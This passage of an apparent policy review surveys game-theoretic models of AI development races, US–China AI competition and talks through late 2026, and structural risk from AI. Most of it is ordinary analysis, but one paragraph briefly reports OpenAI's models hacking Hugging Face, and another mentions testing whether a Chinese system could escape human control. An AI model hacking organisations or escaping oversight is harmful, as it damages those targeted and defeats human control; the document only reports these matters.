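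3. Undercutting gains the laggard nothing if *s*₁ − Δ is no more than (1 − *e*)*s*₁. This simplifies to *s*₁ ≤ Δ/*e*.
4. The leader wants to be as safe as it can while still winning, so it chooses *s*₁ = Δ/*e*, or 1 if Δ/*e* is greater than 1.

The report gives the same result without the algebra. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4. The laggard's expected payoff is then 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 if it accepts defeat, and slightly less than 0.2 if it overtakes. If enmity rises to 1, the leader's safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises from 60 to 80 percent.

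The leader therefore causes the disaster, even though it was always going to win. It cuts its precautions only because the laggard would otherwise overtake it. The model assumes that a team without rivals would choose complete safety, which makes the effect of competition easy to see but leaves out accidents that a careful team might have even without competition.

### The number of teams and what they know

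Armstrong and colleagues also calculated the average risk across many possible races, drawing each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, *µ*. Safety ranges from 0 to 1, so *µ* measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. A weak team can often win by dropping its precautions when *µ* is low, but usually cannot when *µ* is high.

They compared teams that know nobody's capability (including their own), teams that know only their own, and teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

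| Teams | Enmity | *µ* | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 percent | 56 percent | 42 percent |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0 percent | 19 percent | 23 percent |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 percent | 33 percent | 42 percent |
| 5 | 0.5 | 2 | 20 percent | 44 percent | 45 percent |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60 percent | 67 percent | 67 percent |

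Extra teams usually raise the risk. When everyone's capability is known, the risk rises because the best two of five teams tend to be closer in capability than a single pair. Extra teams can lower the risk when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot. With enmity of 0.5 and *µ* of 4, the risk is 4.7 percent for two teams and 4.0 percent for five. In that case only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one.

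The race is safest when no team has any idea where it stands. Each team might then win without cutting corners on safety, and cutting them could ruin that victory. Armstrong and colleagues thought teams were close to this position in 2013, when organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build.

A race can be safer or more dangerous when teams know every team's capability than when they know only their own. Teams that know only their own take risks when they are weak, so a reckless winner is likely only if all the teams happen to be weak. Teams that know every team's capability take risks whenever the top two are close, which happens more often than all the teams being weak if capabilities vary widely. But when skill matters little and enmity is low, the race is safer if teams know each other's capabilities, as the top row of the table shows.

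The report advised merging teams, building trust between them, and favouring research in which recklessness brings little advantage. It concluded that less enmity between teams makes for safer AI ("friendly teams make friendly AIs"). Secrecy was harder to recommend, even where it lowers the risk in the model, because it can interfere with building trust.

### Luck and the effect of secrecy

In the 2013 model, the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck. They modelled two states racing to build a powerful military technology. If one state's score is *k* higher than its rival's, its probability of winning is:

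1 / (1 + exp(−*mk*))

They called *m* the decisiveness of the race. A state that is 0.2 ahead wins 55 percent of the time if *m* is 1, 77 percent if *m* is 6, and 98 percent if *m* is 20. As *m* grows without limit, the effect of luck disappears and the leader's safety again equals its lead divided by enmity.

A more decisive race is usually more dangerous, because giving up a little safety then raises a state's chance of winning by more. Decisiveness also determines whether openness makes the race safer. Openness leads states to compete less if they learn they are far apart, but to cut their precautions drastically if they learn they are close. In the paper's main example, with enmity of 0.9, openness is safer than secrecy when decisiveness (*m*) is below 6 and more dangerous above that.

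Emery-Xu and colleagues suggested that decisiveness is low early in a research programme and rises as scientists learn what works. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries were still publishing important results. By 1942 the American and British governments were much more certain that a bomb was possible, and work became secret and hurried.

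They also used the missile race of the 1950s to show how secrecy can be dangerous. Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were producing missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States rushed to build its own missiles, but learned in 1961 that it had 40 and the Soviet Union had four. This case fits the theory only partly, because the US kept building after it knew it was ahead and had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965.

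The researchers use Sputnik as their example of openness making a close race worse. President Eisenhower had given the American satellite programme low priority until the Soviet launch in October 1957, and the US launched its own satellite within four months. These examples illustrate the mechanisms but do not test them, because the researchers chose cases to fit each combination of secrecy and distance.

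The paper also considered races in which the loser runs dangerous tests too. Each state then benefits less from its own precautions, so both take fewer. A democracy facing an autocratic rival that fears disaster less will also be less careful than it would be against another democracy, because it has to respond to the rival's weaker precautions.

### Frustrated laggards and safer technology

Both of these models describe a single decision. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race over time, so a state can wait until it understands a technology better. In each period, a state may deploy the most powerful version it can build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or do nothing. Its knowledge may then improve, and a state that reaches the highest of three levels of knowledge can deploy the technology without risk.

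They found that a close race can be safer than one with a clear leader, and compared the rivals to runners near the finish. Runners who are level can each hope to win fairly, while someone far behind gives up. The dangerous runner is slightly behind, hates losing, and could still win by taking a shortcut. The leader may then take more risks too, to end the race before that rival causes a disaster.

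This conflicts with the 2013 model, in which a larger lead always makes the winner safer or leaves it equally safe. In that model only the winner uses its technology, so a desperate laggard can do no damage. Stafford and colleagues assumed that a laggard can deploy something dangerous while the leader is still being careful. Their assumption seems more realistic for weapons that a country can use before they are finished than for a single AI system that decides the outcome once it exists.

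They also found that making a technology safer can increase the overall risk. In an example with enmity of 0.3, the states always deploy their most powerful versions if each attempt has less than about a 17 percent chance of causing a disaster. Above about 20 percent, they can settle on a much more cautious arrangement in which both wait while one is ahead and use only the weaker version if they draw level. Research that reduced the risk of each attempt from 21 to 16 percent could therefore make a disaster more likely, because the states would stop being careful.

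In Stafford and colleagues' model, once states are willing to deploy their most powerful technology anyway, any further improvement in its safety reduces the risk. They did not conclude that safety research is harmful, but they suggested that researchers might sometimes wait to share partial results, or work on the safety of a less powerful version that states could use instead. Reducing enmity never raised the risk in the model.

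Another option is to reward a laggard for staying out of the race. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) modelled a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries using nuclear power do not build nuclear weapons.

In 2026, experimenters began to test how people behave in such races. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* reports that participants who were behind were more likely to develop AI unsafely. They also responded to what their opponent had done in the previous round. The first finding supports the idea of a frustrated laggard, although the participants were not running AI companies or risking a real catastrophe.

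*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a game of this kind in more detail. A safe move advances a player by one step and costs money, while an unsafe move advances the player by 1.5 steps but makes a setback more likely if that player wins. Nobody knows in advance how many rounds there will be. Frontier language models that played the game followed more extreme policies than people did, which is a reason for caution about using AI systems as substitutes for human participants.

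### When regulation would help

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, asked when a race needs regulation. They used evolutionary game theory, in which players copy strategies that have worked for others instead of calculating the best response. In their model, a developer that ignores safety works *s* times as fast as a careful one, but has a probability *p* of a setback that destroys its gains. If two developers finish together, they split the prize.

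When the race is short, the final prize matters far more than any income along the way. Two unsafe developers then reach the prize *s* times as fast as two safe ones, but each keeps its share with probability 1 − *p*. Both would be better off safe if *s*(1 − *p*) is less than 1, which means:

*p* > 1 − 1/*s*

This does not mean that they will choose to be safe. A safe developer gets half the prize against another safe one and nothing against an unsafe one. Before allowing for speed and setbacks, an unsafe developer gets the whole prize against a safe rival and half against an unsafe one, which is three times as much in total. Safe behaviour therefore spreads only if:

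*p* > 1 − 1/(3*s*)

Suppose ignoring safety makes development 1.5 times as fast. If the chance of a setback is above 78 percent, developers will be careful without regulation. If it is between 33 and 78 percent, they will race even though they would all do better by being careful, so regulation helps. Below 33 percent, regulation makes the developers worse off because the extra speed is worth the risk.

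In a long race, income earned along the way matters more, and careful developers do better. Han and colleagues even found conditions in which a government should encourage more risk-taking. They warned more generally that a rule designed for a short race could do harm in a long one.

This is a useful warning about badly timed rules but a weak argument against regulating catastrophic risks. The paper measures welfare as the developers' average payoff. Its results are much the same when several developers share a setback, but that average still excludes the rest of humanity, who are not in the race and could die in the disaster. A government that counts that harm has reason to intervene at much lower probabilities of disaster.

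### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

By 2024 the argument had moved to whether two states would want to race if each could be confident that the other would not. Katzke and Futerman, who used the racers' own assumptions to argue against racing to superintelligence, described the race as a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does and races only out of fear that the other will. They argued that many people mistake it for a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does.

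Their example gives one state these payoffs:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 10 | 0 |
| Race | 2 | 1 |

If the rival races, racing gives a higher payoff than holding back (1 versus 0), but if the rival holds back, holding back is much better than racing (10 versus 2). If racing while the rival holds back were worth 12 instead of 2, racing would always be better and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma.

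The difference matters for treaties. Suppose a state thinks its rival will hold back with probability *q*. Its expected payoff is 10*q* from restraint and 2*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + *q*, from racing. Restraint is better if *q* is above 1/9, or about 11 percent. In a prisoner's dilemma, racing would be better however confident the state was. Katzke and Futerman concluded that inspectors could make mistakes without ruining an agreement, since neither side would be looking for a chance to cheat.

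The numbers are illustrative. If mutual restraint were worth 3 instead of 10, the confidence a state needed would rise to more than 50 percent. Katzke and Futerman also accepted that fear of a rival could make racing rational even if it endangered everyone. The US government, for example, might see a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20 percent chance that China would otherwise build one. If it considered those outcomes equally bad, it would race.

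They thought that counting the danger of war and the threat to democracy would change this calculation. That is plausible for a country as a whole, but less so for its leaders. A president who expected to control superintelligence might not regard the end of democratic checks as a loss, in which case the president's payoffs would differ from the citizens'.

Katzke and Futerman were also optimistic about verification. Most AI has both civilian and military uses, which makes it hard to inspect without revealing secrets. A superintelligence project would be easier to distinguish because it would need enormous data centres. They admitted this could change if developers learned to spread training across many sites.

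*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats the race as a prisoner's dilemma. It measures a country's security as its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's. A country that pauses always loses security by this measure, since the formula contains no term for a disaster. So the two papers reach different conclusions mostly because they assume different goals. *Against racing to AGI* also presents the prisoner's dilemma, but in order to reject it, and notes that the order of the payoffs matters more than their size.

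*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) likewise argued that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. None of these papers can settle what governments want, but the trust dilemma shows that self-interest alone does not make a race inevitable.

### Models of a slower race, 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for AI companies to slow down so that safety research could catch up, and the heads of several rival companies supported the idea. Economists quickly began to model whether companies would slow down without being forced.

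*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can change speed at any time, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). Safety knowledge improves on its own at a constant rate, *g*, which is less than 1. There is no danger while the more advanced company stays within what safety knowledge can handle. Beyond that, a disaster could end both companies' profits at any time.

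A company's profit grows with its own capability at rate *α* and shrinks with its rival's at rate *β*. The outcome depends on how these rates compare with the effective hazard, a single number that summarises how dangerous racing is:

| Effective hazard | What the companies can settle on |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) | Racing, but not lasting restraint |
| Between the two cutoffs | Either racing or restraint |
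| Above (1 − *g*)*α* | Restraint, but not unconditional racing |

If *α* is 2, *β* is 1 and *g* is 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Between them, both companies would prefer restraint, but neither can bring it about alone. A company that slows down while its rival keeps racing loses its lead and gains only a short period of safety. This is close to Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma, although the players are companies rather than states.

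The result for low hazards is less reassuring. Companies count only their own lost profits, so a risk too small to slow them down could still be far too large for everyone else. Fudenberg and Koh noted that restraint would be easier if the companies cared about harm to others.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models how competition affects the period from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses the best human experts in every field. In the model, three racing labs get through this period in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that sets how much computing power every lab can use to improve its AI, they take 69 months and the chance falls to 4 percent.

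These figures are much less certain than they look. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of competition so that labs in the model would race at the assumed speed. The model therefore shows what would follow if competition made labs go this fast, but not that it does. Gan states that the numbers describe a scenario and are not estimates of the actual risk.

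The model is more useful for comparing policies. One lab that slows down alone achieves much less than a rule that slows all of them, because its rivals slow down only partly. Gan also applied the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which six leading AI and chip companies agreed to safety controls and audits in September 2026. The accord doesn't limit speed, so in the model it doesn't slow the race, although audits can make the labs' work safer.

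### Why the models disagree about openness

Fudenberg and Koh found that secrecy makes restraint harder, whereas Armstrong and colleagues called extra information a danger. Fudenberg and Koh considered companies that can hide their best models for a while before releasing them. A longer delay lets a company build a larger lead before its rival notices and responds. When the hazard is in the middle range, restraint may last only if the delay is short enough.

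The disagreement arises mainly because some models assume a single decision and others assume a continuing race. With a single decision, a team uses information about its rivals to judge how hard it must compete, and it becomes more reckless when it learns that a rival is close. In a continuing race, each side can also use information to check whether the other is keeping a promise, and respond if it is not. Openness is therefore more valuable when rivals have agreed to slow down, or might agree, than when they are certain to race.

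It also matters whether rivals learn only that a competitor has a better model or also get the methods behind it. Gan found that if every lab immediately published its discoveries, all of them would slow to the pace of the common rule, because none could get ahead. This result depends on full, immediate sharing, but real labs keep some work private. Published methods also reach foreign rivals that have not agreed to any rules. Stafford and colleagues were more worried about leaks, which can turn a state too weak to compete into a dangerous laggard.

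Reports on the capabilities of unreleased models seem like a better choice for a regulator than forced publication of methods. They would help companies check on each other without giving a company that is behind much new technology. But even these reports could speed up a close race if there were no agreement.

### Weaknesses and the modellers' replies

Most of these models assume a single prize and a finish line. Garfinkel's doubts about a sudden leap to superintelligence also apply to them, since a race has no obvious winner if AI improves gradually and many companies make money from it. Emery-Xu and colleagues defended the assumption by arguing that some technologies could cause an abrupt shift in power. Han and colleagues allowed for income along the way, and Fudenberg and Koh removed the finish line. Competition is still dangerous with these changes, so the danger does not depend on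 a single prize.

Another problem is that the models usually keep enmity fixed throughout a race, although governments and companies can become more hostile because they think they are racing. The journal version of *To Regulate or Not* (2020) acknowledges that believing there is a race can start one. A model with fixed enmity can show how much reducing enmity would help, but not how to reduce it or whether talk of a race is increasing it.

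The simplest models also assume that safety only holds a developer back. In an online discussion of the 2013 report, *ai arms race*, a commenter argued that developers might need some safety to make AI that works in the real world. This is a good point about everyday reliability, since customers will not pay for a system that keeps failing. It is weaker for rare disasters, because a developer can run the risk of one for years without losing customers.

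The most serious weakness is the lack of data. Nobody has measured the enmity between two AI companies, or how decisive their race is, and some results reverse when the assumed values change. Han and colleagues replied that researchers cannot wait for data, because people can rarely predict a technology's effects until it is widespread. That is a reasonable defence of building models, but not of relying on any one of them. Conclusions that hold across several models, such as the benefit of reducing enmity, deserve more confidence than those that depend on a particular assumed value.

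### Influence on policy

The race models of 2022 and 2023 were poorly suited to the regulation then under discussion because they mostly concerned states and military technology, while the new rules were for companies. Regulators also have no test for enmity between competitors comparable to the tests for dangerous abilities in an AI system. The advice could be awkward too, since few officials would want to announce that a safer technology might increase the risk.

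It is uncertain whether any race model has influenced policy. The papers make recommendations but do not identify a law, treaty or company commitment that resulted from them. Any influence may have come through the people who worked on the models. Robert Trager worked on three of them and helped write "Frontier AI Regulation", and Dafoe worked on one and later took a senior post at DeepMind.

By 2026, influence in the other direction was much easier to see. Fudenberg and Koh took up Amodei's proposal within weeks and thanked Dafoe and Kokotajlo for their comments. Gan assessed the White House Accord less than three months after the companies signed it.

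## US–China competition as the common picture of the race

In a race model the rivals are interchangeable, and the modeller studies how their incentives affect the chance of a disaster that would hurt all of them. Public debate in the United States has instead mostly been about whether America or China will win.

Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI race for strategic advantage*, gave an early warning about describing AI development as a race. They distinguished the risks of this language from those of an actual race, and thought that either could encourage developers to cut corners on safety or make conflict more likely. Talk alone can have these effects because a government that hears its rival speak of a race has reason to speed up, which then looks like proof that the race is real. Such a belief can drive a build-up even when it is mistaken, as in the late 1950s, when the United States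 expanded its missile force in response to a Soviet lead that did not exist.

Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh, both then at Cambridge, accepted that the language of a race also reflected real changes. Companies were competing for a small pool of skilled researchers, and China had announced plans in 2017 to become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030.

### American policy documents, 2021 to 2025

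The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created and Eric Schmidt chaired, published its final report in March 2021. The report warned that China could overtake the United States in AI within a decade, and the second of its two parts was titled "Winning the Technology Competition". The commission wanted the government to spend $32 billion a year on non-military AI research by 2026 and to keep American chips at least two generations ahead of China's. But to avoid a shared disaster, it also recommended talks with China about how AI might destabilise a crisis, and wanted China and Russia to promise that only humans would authorise the use of nuclear weapons.

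In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that a lead of a couple of generations in chips was no longer enough and that the US needed "as large of a lead as possible". On 7 October the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and of equipment for making advanced chips. The department justified the restrictions mainly by citing China's military use of the technology. Even so, when a country seeks a lead with no upper limit, a rival cannot easily tell whether it is seeking dominance.

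In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei proposed a more generous version. A coalition of democracies would develop AI quickly, keep chips from its adversaries and gain a clear lead, even if only a temporary one. It would then offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that supported it, somewhat as the US had offered civilian nuclear technology in the 1950s. This goes further towards sharing than the government documents do, but countries would have to take sides to benefit.

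On 19 November 2024 the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The journalist Garrison Lovely objected that the commission had given hardly any evidence that China was doing the same. Three days before the recommendation, Biden and Xi Jinping had agreed in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments had put this in writing.

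In July 2025, the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, titled *Winning the Race*. The plan compares AI to the space race and calls it "imperative" that the United States and its allies win. It includes some safety work, such as research on understanding and controlling AI systems and tests of frontier models for national security risks. It treats international bodies mainly as places to counter Chinese influence. Three days after the plan was published, China's premier proposed a new world organisation for cooperation on AI.

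### Evidence on China's aims

Katzke and Futerman argued that each side would hold back as long as the other did. If they are right, a lot depends on what China wants, and the American documents mostly rely on assumptions about that.

There is good evidence that Chinese companies are competing at the frontier. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said that the company's goal is AGI. In late 2024 DeepSeek reproduced key parts of OpenAI's newest model about two months after its release. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) reports that by the spring of 2026 Trump's science adviser was accusing Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI from American companies. If the accusation is true, Chinese companies want very much to keep up, but the case for American speed is also weaker, because faster American progress gives them better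 models to copy.

There is much less evidence of a Chinese government programme to reach AGI first. Beijing's main AI policy of 2025, "AI Plus", promotes the use of AI across the economy. It aims for adoption of intelligent devices and AI agents to exceed 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. These targets fit a government that wants productive factories and offices, although a country can pursue wide use and AGI at the same time.

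The evidence from chips is mixed. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that looser American chip controls were among Xi's main requests at his September 2026 summit with Trump. Yet Chinese buyers were ordering few H200s, the best Nvidia chip they could get under licence. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent attributed this to China's effort to build its own chips, which he thought were probably many years behind, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A government that expected the race to end within a year or two would presumably want every chip it could buy. China's behaviour looks more like preparation for a long contest in which it does not depend on American suppliers.

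China's record on safety was poor until recently. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke 2026), a Bloomberg column, cites an analysis of 857 model releases since 2021, of which only 3.6 percent, about 31, came with a safety report from the developer. In the autumn of 2026, several large companies changed course. Tencent published an 81-page account of its Hy4 model that included outside tests for extreme risks, DeepSeek paid for an assessment of whether one of its systems could escape human control, and Moonshot reduced the hacking abilities of its latest model. The Chinese government's September AI safety framework added loss of control to its list of risks.

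This evidence counts against the claim that Chinese developers and officials will ignore safety whatever the United States does, though it doesn't rule out a secret programme. Thorbecke gives another reason to take their interest in safety seriously: the Communist Party has little to gain from machines that might threaten its control.

### The case for speed and the objections to it

The case for speed rests on what an authoritarian government might do with superintelligence. If such a government built it first, the argument goes, everyone else's caution would have been useless. Aschenbrenner added in 2024 that a comfortable lead would give the US time to make its systems safe, whereas a close race would not. In November 2026, Bessent argued that American laboratories had to stay ahead because that was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were already using.

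These are strong reasons for the US not to slow down alone, but much weaker reasons to refuse a limit that both countries accept and can check, because neither would then give up its position. Aschenbrenner's argument also works only if the leader eventually uses its lead to proceed more cautiously, which a country trying to keep the largest possible lead would never do.

One counterexample to Bessent's argument is a case in which an American lead did not protect a company. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, told the UN Security Council that safeguards on closed American models blocked his staff from using those models to defend the company, so they used an open Chinese model instead.

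Other critics think "race" is the wrong word. Jeffrey Ding, whose earlier work appeared in GovAI's lists, argued in a 2024 book on technology and great powers that countries have risen more by spreading general-purpose technologies through their economies than by inventing them first. On that view, the country with the best model in a given month gains little unless its businesses can use it. In June 2026 the Bennett School (2026), a public policy centre at Cambridge, published an anthology that argues the race picture hides the political, economic and institutional forces that shape AI. Its contributors include the strategist Lawrence Freedman and the former Japanese foreign minister Taro Kono.

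Dropping the word "race" would not end the rivalry. *The Great AI Game*, a paper from the Austrian institute oiip, is subtitled "The Race That Isn't One" but still describes states and firms using a wide range of policies to keep their advantage. Ding's historical cases involve technologies that took decades to spread. They are a weaker guide if AI can soon do most AI research, because a short lead would then matter much more.

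The word "race" fits the leading companies better than it fits the two governments. Laboratories often cite China as the reason they cannot slow down, but as Thorbecke (2026) observed in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, the strongest pressure since ChatGPT seems to have come from one another. Sam Altman told the Security Council in September 2026 that OpenAI had slowed its own development before and would do so again, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that competition leaves companies no choice.

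### What the national picture kept from the models

The public debate kept the models' starting point, that a developer with a close rival risks falling behind if it is cautious. It also kept the idea that a larger lead can make the leader safer, which is the best theoretical argument for chip controls.

The common picture of a US–China race largely lost sight of enmity. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the winner's safety equals its lead divided by enmity. Suppose chip controls increase the American lead from 0.2 to 0.3. If enmity stays at 0.5, safety rises from 0.4 to 0.6. But if the controls also anger China enough to raise enmity to 0.75, safety stays at 0.4, and at an enmity of 1 it falls to 0.3. The controls improve safety only if they increase the lead by a larger proportion than they increase enmity. An argument for them based only on the lead is therefore incomplete, though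 nobody has measured either effect.

The comparison with the space race also leaves out mutual risk. The Soviet Union lost prestige when Americans reached the moon first, but in the race models an accident by the winner destroys the loser too. Each side therefore benefits from the other's precautions and might even want to help with them.

Describing the race as one between two countries leaves out the competition between companies within each country. If two American companies are nearly level, a larger US lead over China does not make either of them feel safe enough to slow down. Domestic rules or an agreement between the companies would do more to reassure them.

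Some later work still made these points. Four years after his commission's report, Schmidt co-wrote "Superintelligence Strategy", which warns against a bid for monopoly. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) considers whether the race itself might be the greatest danger. It describes traditional arms control as poorly suited to AGI and proposes alternatives, including an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian uses.

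### The talks of September 2026

American and Chinese officials met about AI in Geneva in May 2024, but official talks on AI safety then stopped for about two years. Before the talks resumed, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster warned that they could be another attempt to contain China's rise. In *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous*, Gewirtz and Sheehan (2026) judged that neither country was ready to slow down but that the two had plenty to discuss.

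Trump publicly opposed new rules. On 22 September he told the UN General Assembly that the US rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, and two days later he posted that "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the Department of Justice). That week, Bessent met the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents affecting national security.

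After Xi's state visit to Washington, both governments put in writing that they had agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. The texts are nearly identical except for the name of the technology. The White House wrote "Super Intelligence" and reported that both sides had agreed to the term, while *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, uses "AI" throughout. Neither text defines an incident. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear what would be serious enough to report or how much each side would tell the other.

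Dario Amodei had asked the Security Council for small agreements first, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then ways for countries to verify each other's commitments, and then a global alert system. The US and Chinese governments started with a bilateral channel, a version of the last step, and postponed the others. Such a channel can still be useful without the earlier steps, because each side can use it to explain an accident before the other mistakes it for an attack.

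### Shenzhen and China's draft export controls

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told reporters afterwards that they agreed some "joint guardrails" were needed, but gave no details. He also used the visit to oppose global AI rules, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). On television the next day, Bessent described an understanding about military AI.

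| Subject | American side | Chinese side |
|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue and incident channel, September | In the White House fact sheet | In the foreign ministry's list |
| Human control of AI, November | Trump's spoken remark about "joint guardrails" | One sentence, as Xi's view of what both countries should do |
| Humans in military decisions, November | Bessent's television interview | Not in the official account |

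The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), records a joint decision to draw up an action plan for relations in general, but noticeably no agreement on military AI. Voice of America did not find the military understanding in any written statement released after the talks.

Bessent's wording varied. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and later that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. A drone that picks its own target during a battle would break the first rule but might comply with the second. Without a written agreement, each government can choose the version it prefers. The Lima statement of 2024 was in writing, though it covered only nuclear weapons.

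Meanwhile, both countries were moving to restrict technology exports. On 16 November, three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its chip controls again, including for overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. A month earlier, China had proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. The draft covers the deployment of restricted models abroad but not foreign customers' use of them through websites and apps, and it exempts technology that is already public. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, reported that companies must register exports of the listed technologies until a final list takes effect.

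China's commerce ministry said one of its aims was to prevent misuse, and the controls could slow the spread of dangerous abilities. But each country set its controls on its own. Both were restricting what they shared and neither was giving anything up, which is far from the exchange in Stafford and Trager's pact.

The talks therefore only partly revived the cooperative side of race research. Both governments acknowledged a shared danger that was mostly missing from the documents of 2024 and 2025, and regular contact may reduce hostility a little. Analysts quoted in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) valued the September summit mainly for its working groups, which could keep disputes from escalating. No agreement limits the speed of development or lets either side check what the other is building. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20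 summit in Miami.

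## Structural risk and the focus of regulation on individual models

The rivalry between the United States and China could end in disaster even if neither government wants one and all of their AI systems work as intended. Researchers call this structural risk because it arises from how AI changes incentives and the balance of power, without a malfunction or a malicious user. They often discussed it in early work on AI governance, but the best-known rules for advanced AI from 2023 and 2024 apply to individual models and the companies that make them.

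### Accidents, misuse and structure

In the late 2010s, people usually divided the dangers of AI into accidents and misuse. In an accident, a system behaves in a way nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads the road. In misuse, someone uses a working system to do harm, for example by faking a video to disrupt an election. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued in *Thinking About Risks From AI* that this division leaves out a great deal.

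Classifying AI risks as misuse or accidents focuses attention on the last step before the harm. People look for the system that failed or the person who misused the technology, then punish the culprit, restrict the tool or ask engineers to be more careful. But the chain of causes is often much longer, with more places to intervene. Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe compared this to an avalanche. If a slope is steep enough, stopping one hiker from setting it off achieves little, because another soon will.

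The First World War has been used to illustrate structural risk. Some scholars think railways helped to cause it, because interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. The trains ran as their builders intended, and nobody misused them.

Competition also affects the safety of AI. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian. The car had detected her early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, though commentators first blamed its vision system. Engineers had switched the brake off because they feared an oversensitive one would make the car look worse than its competitors. They also wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit.

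This case is partly an accident and partly the result of bad incentives. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* therefore treats structure as a way of looking at any risk, so it makes little sense to ask what proportion of AI risk is structural. One of the people who wrote it later found even this too abstract, and preferred to say that harm comes from malice, incompetence, incentives or a mixture of them. That simplification is sensible, and it still separates incentives from incompetence, which matters for policy because better engineers cannot correct a bad incentive.

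### Nuclear forces that AI makes easier to find

The ability to retaliate keeps nuclear deterrence stable, and states protect it by hiding missiles in submarines and on mobile launchers. AI could help a state find another state's missiles by combining and analysing data from many sensors. Zwetsloot and Dafoe noted that even a state with purely defensive aims might then feel pressure to escalate first in a crisis, before it lost its weapons.

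A simple calculation shows where the pressure comes from. Suppose two states have 100 missiles each, and a leader wants only to minimise the number that hit the leader's own country. If the leader waits and the rival attacks with probability *p*, the country can expect 100*p* hits. If the leader strikes first and destroys a share *f* of the rival's missiles, the rest come back, which makes 100(1 − *f*) hits. Striking first looks better if:

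*p* > 1 − *f*

| Share of the rival's missiles that a first strike destroys | Probability of attack above which striking first looks better |
|---|---|
| 5 percent | 95 percent |
| 50 percent | 50 percent |
| 90 percent | 10 percent |

Real leaders also care about the people they would kill, so they would need far more provocation than the table suggests. But better tracking still gives them more reason to strike. Each leader's fear also increases the other's, because each knows that the other has more reason to strike and so raises their estimate of *p*.

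Nothing in this example has failed. The AI finds submarines accurately, the officers using it are trying to defend their country, and neither leader wants a war. If war comes, the fighting might not involve AI. Zwetsloot and Dafoe did not claim to know how plausible the scenario is, but they saw the same pattern elsewhere. If AI helps hackers more than defenders, for instance, states have more reason to break into each other's networks before a crisis begins.

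### "Systemic risk" and compute thresholds

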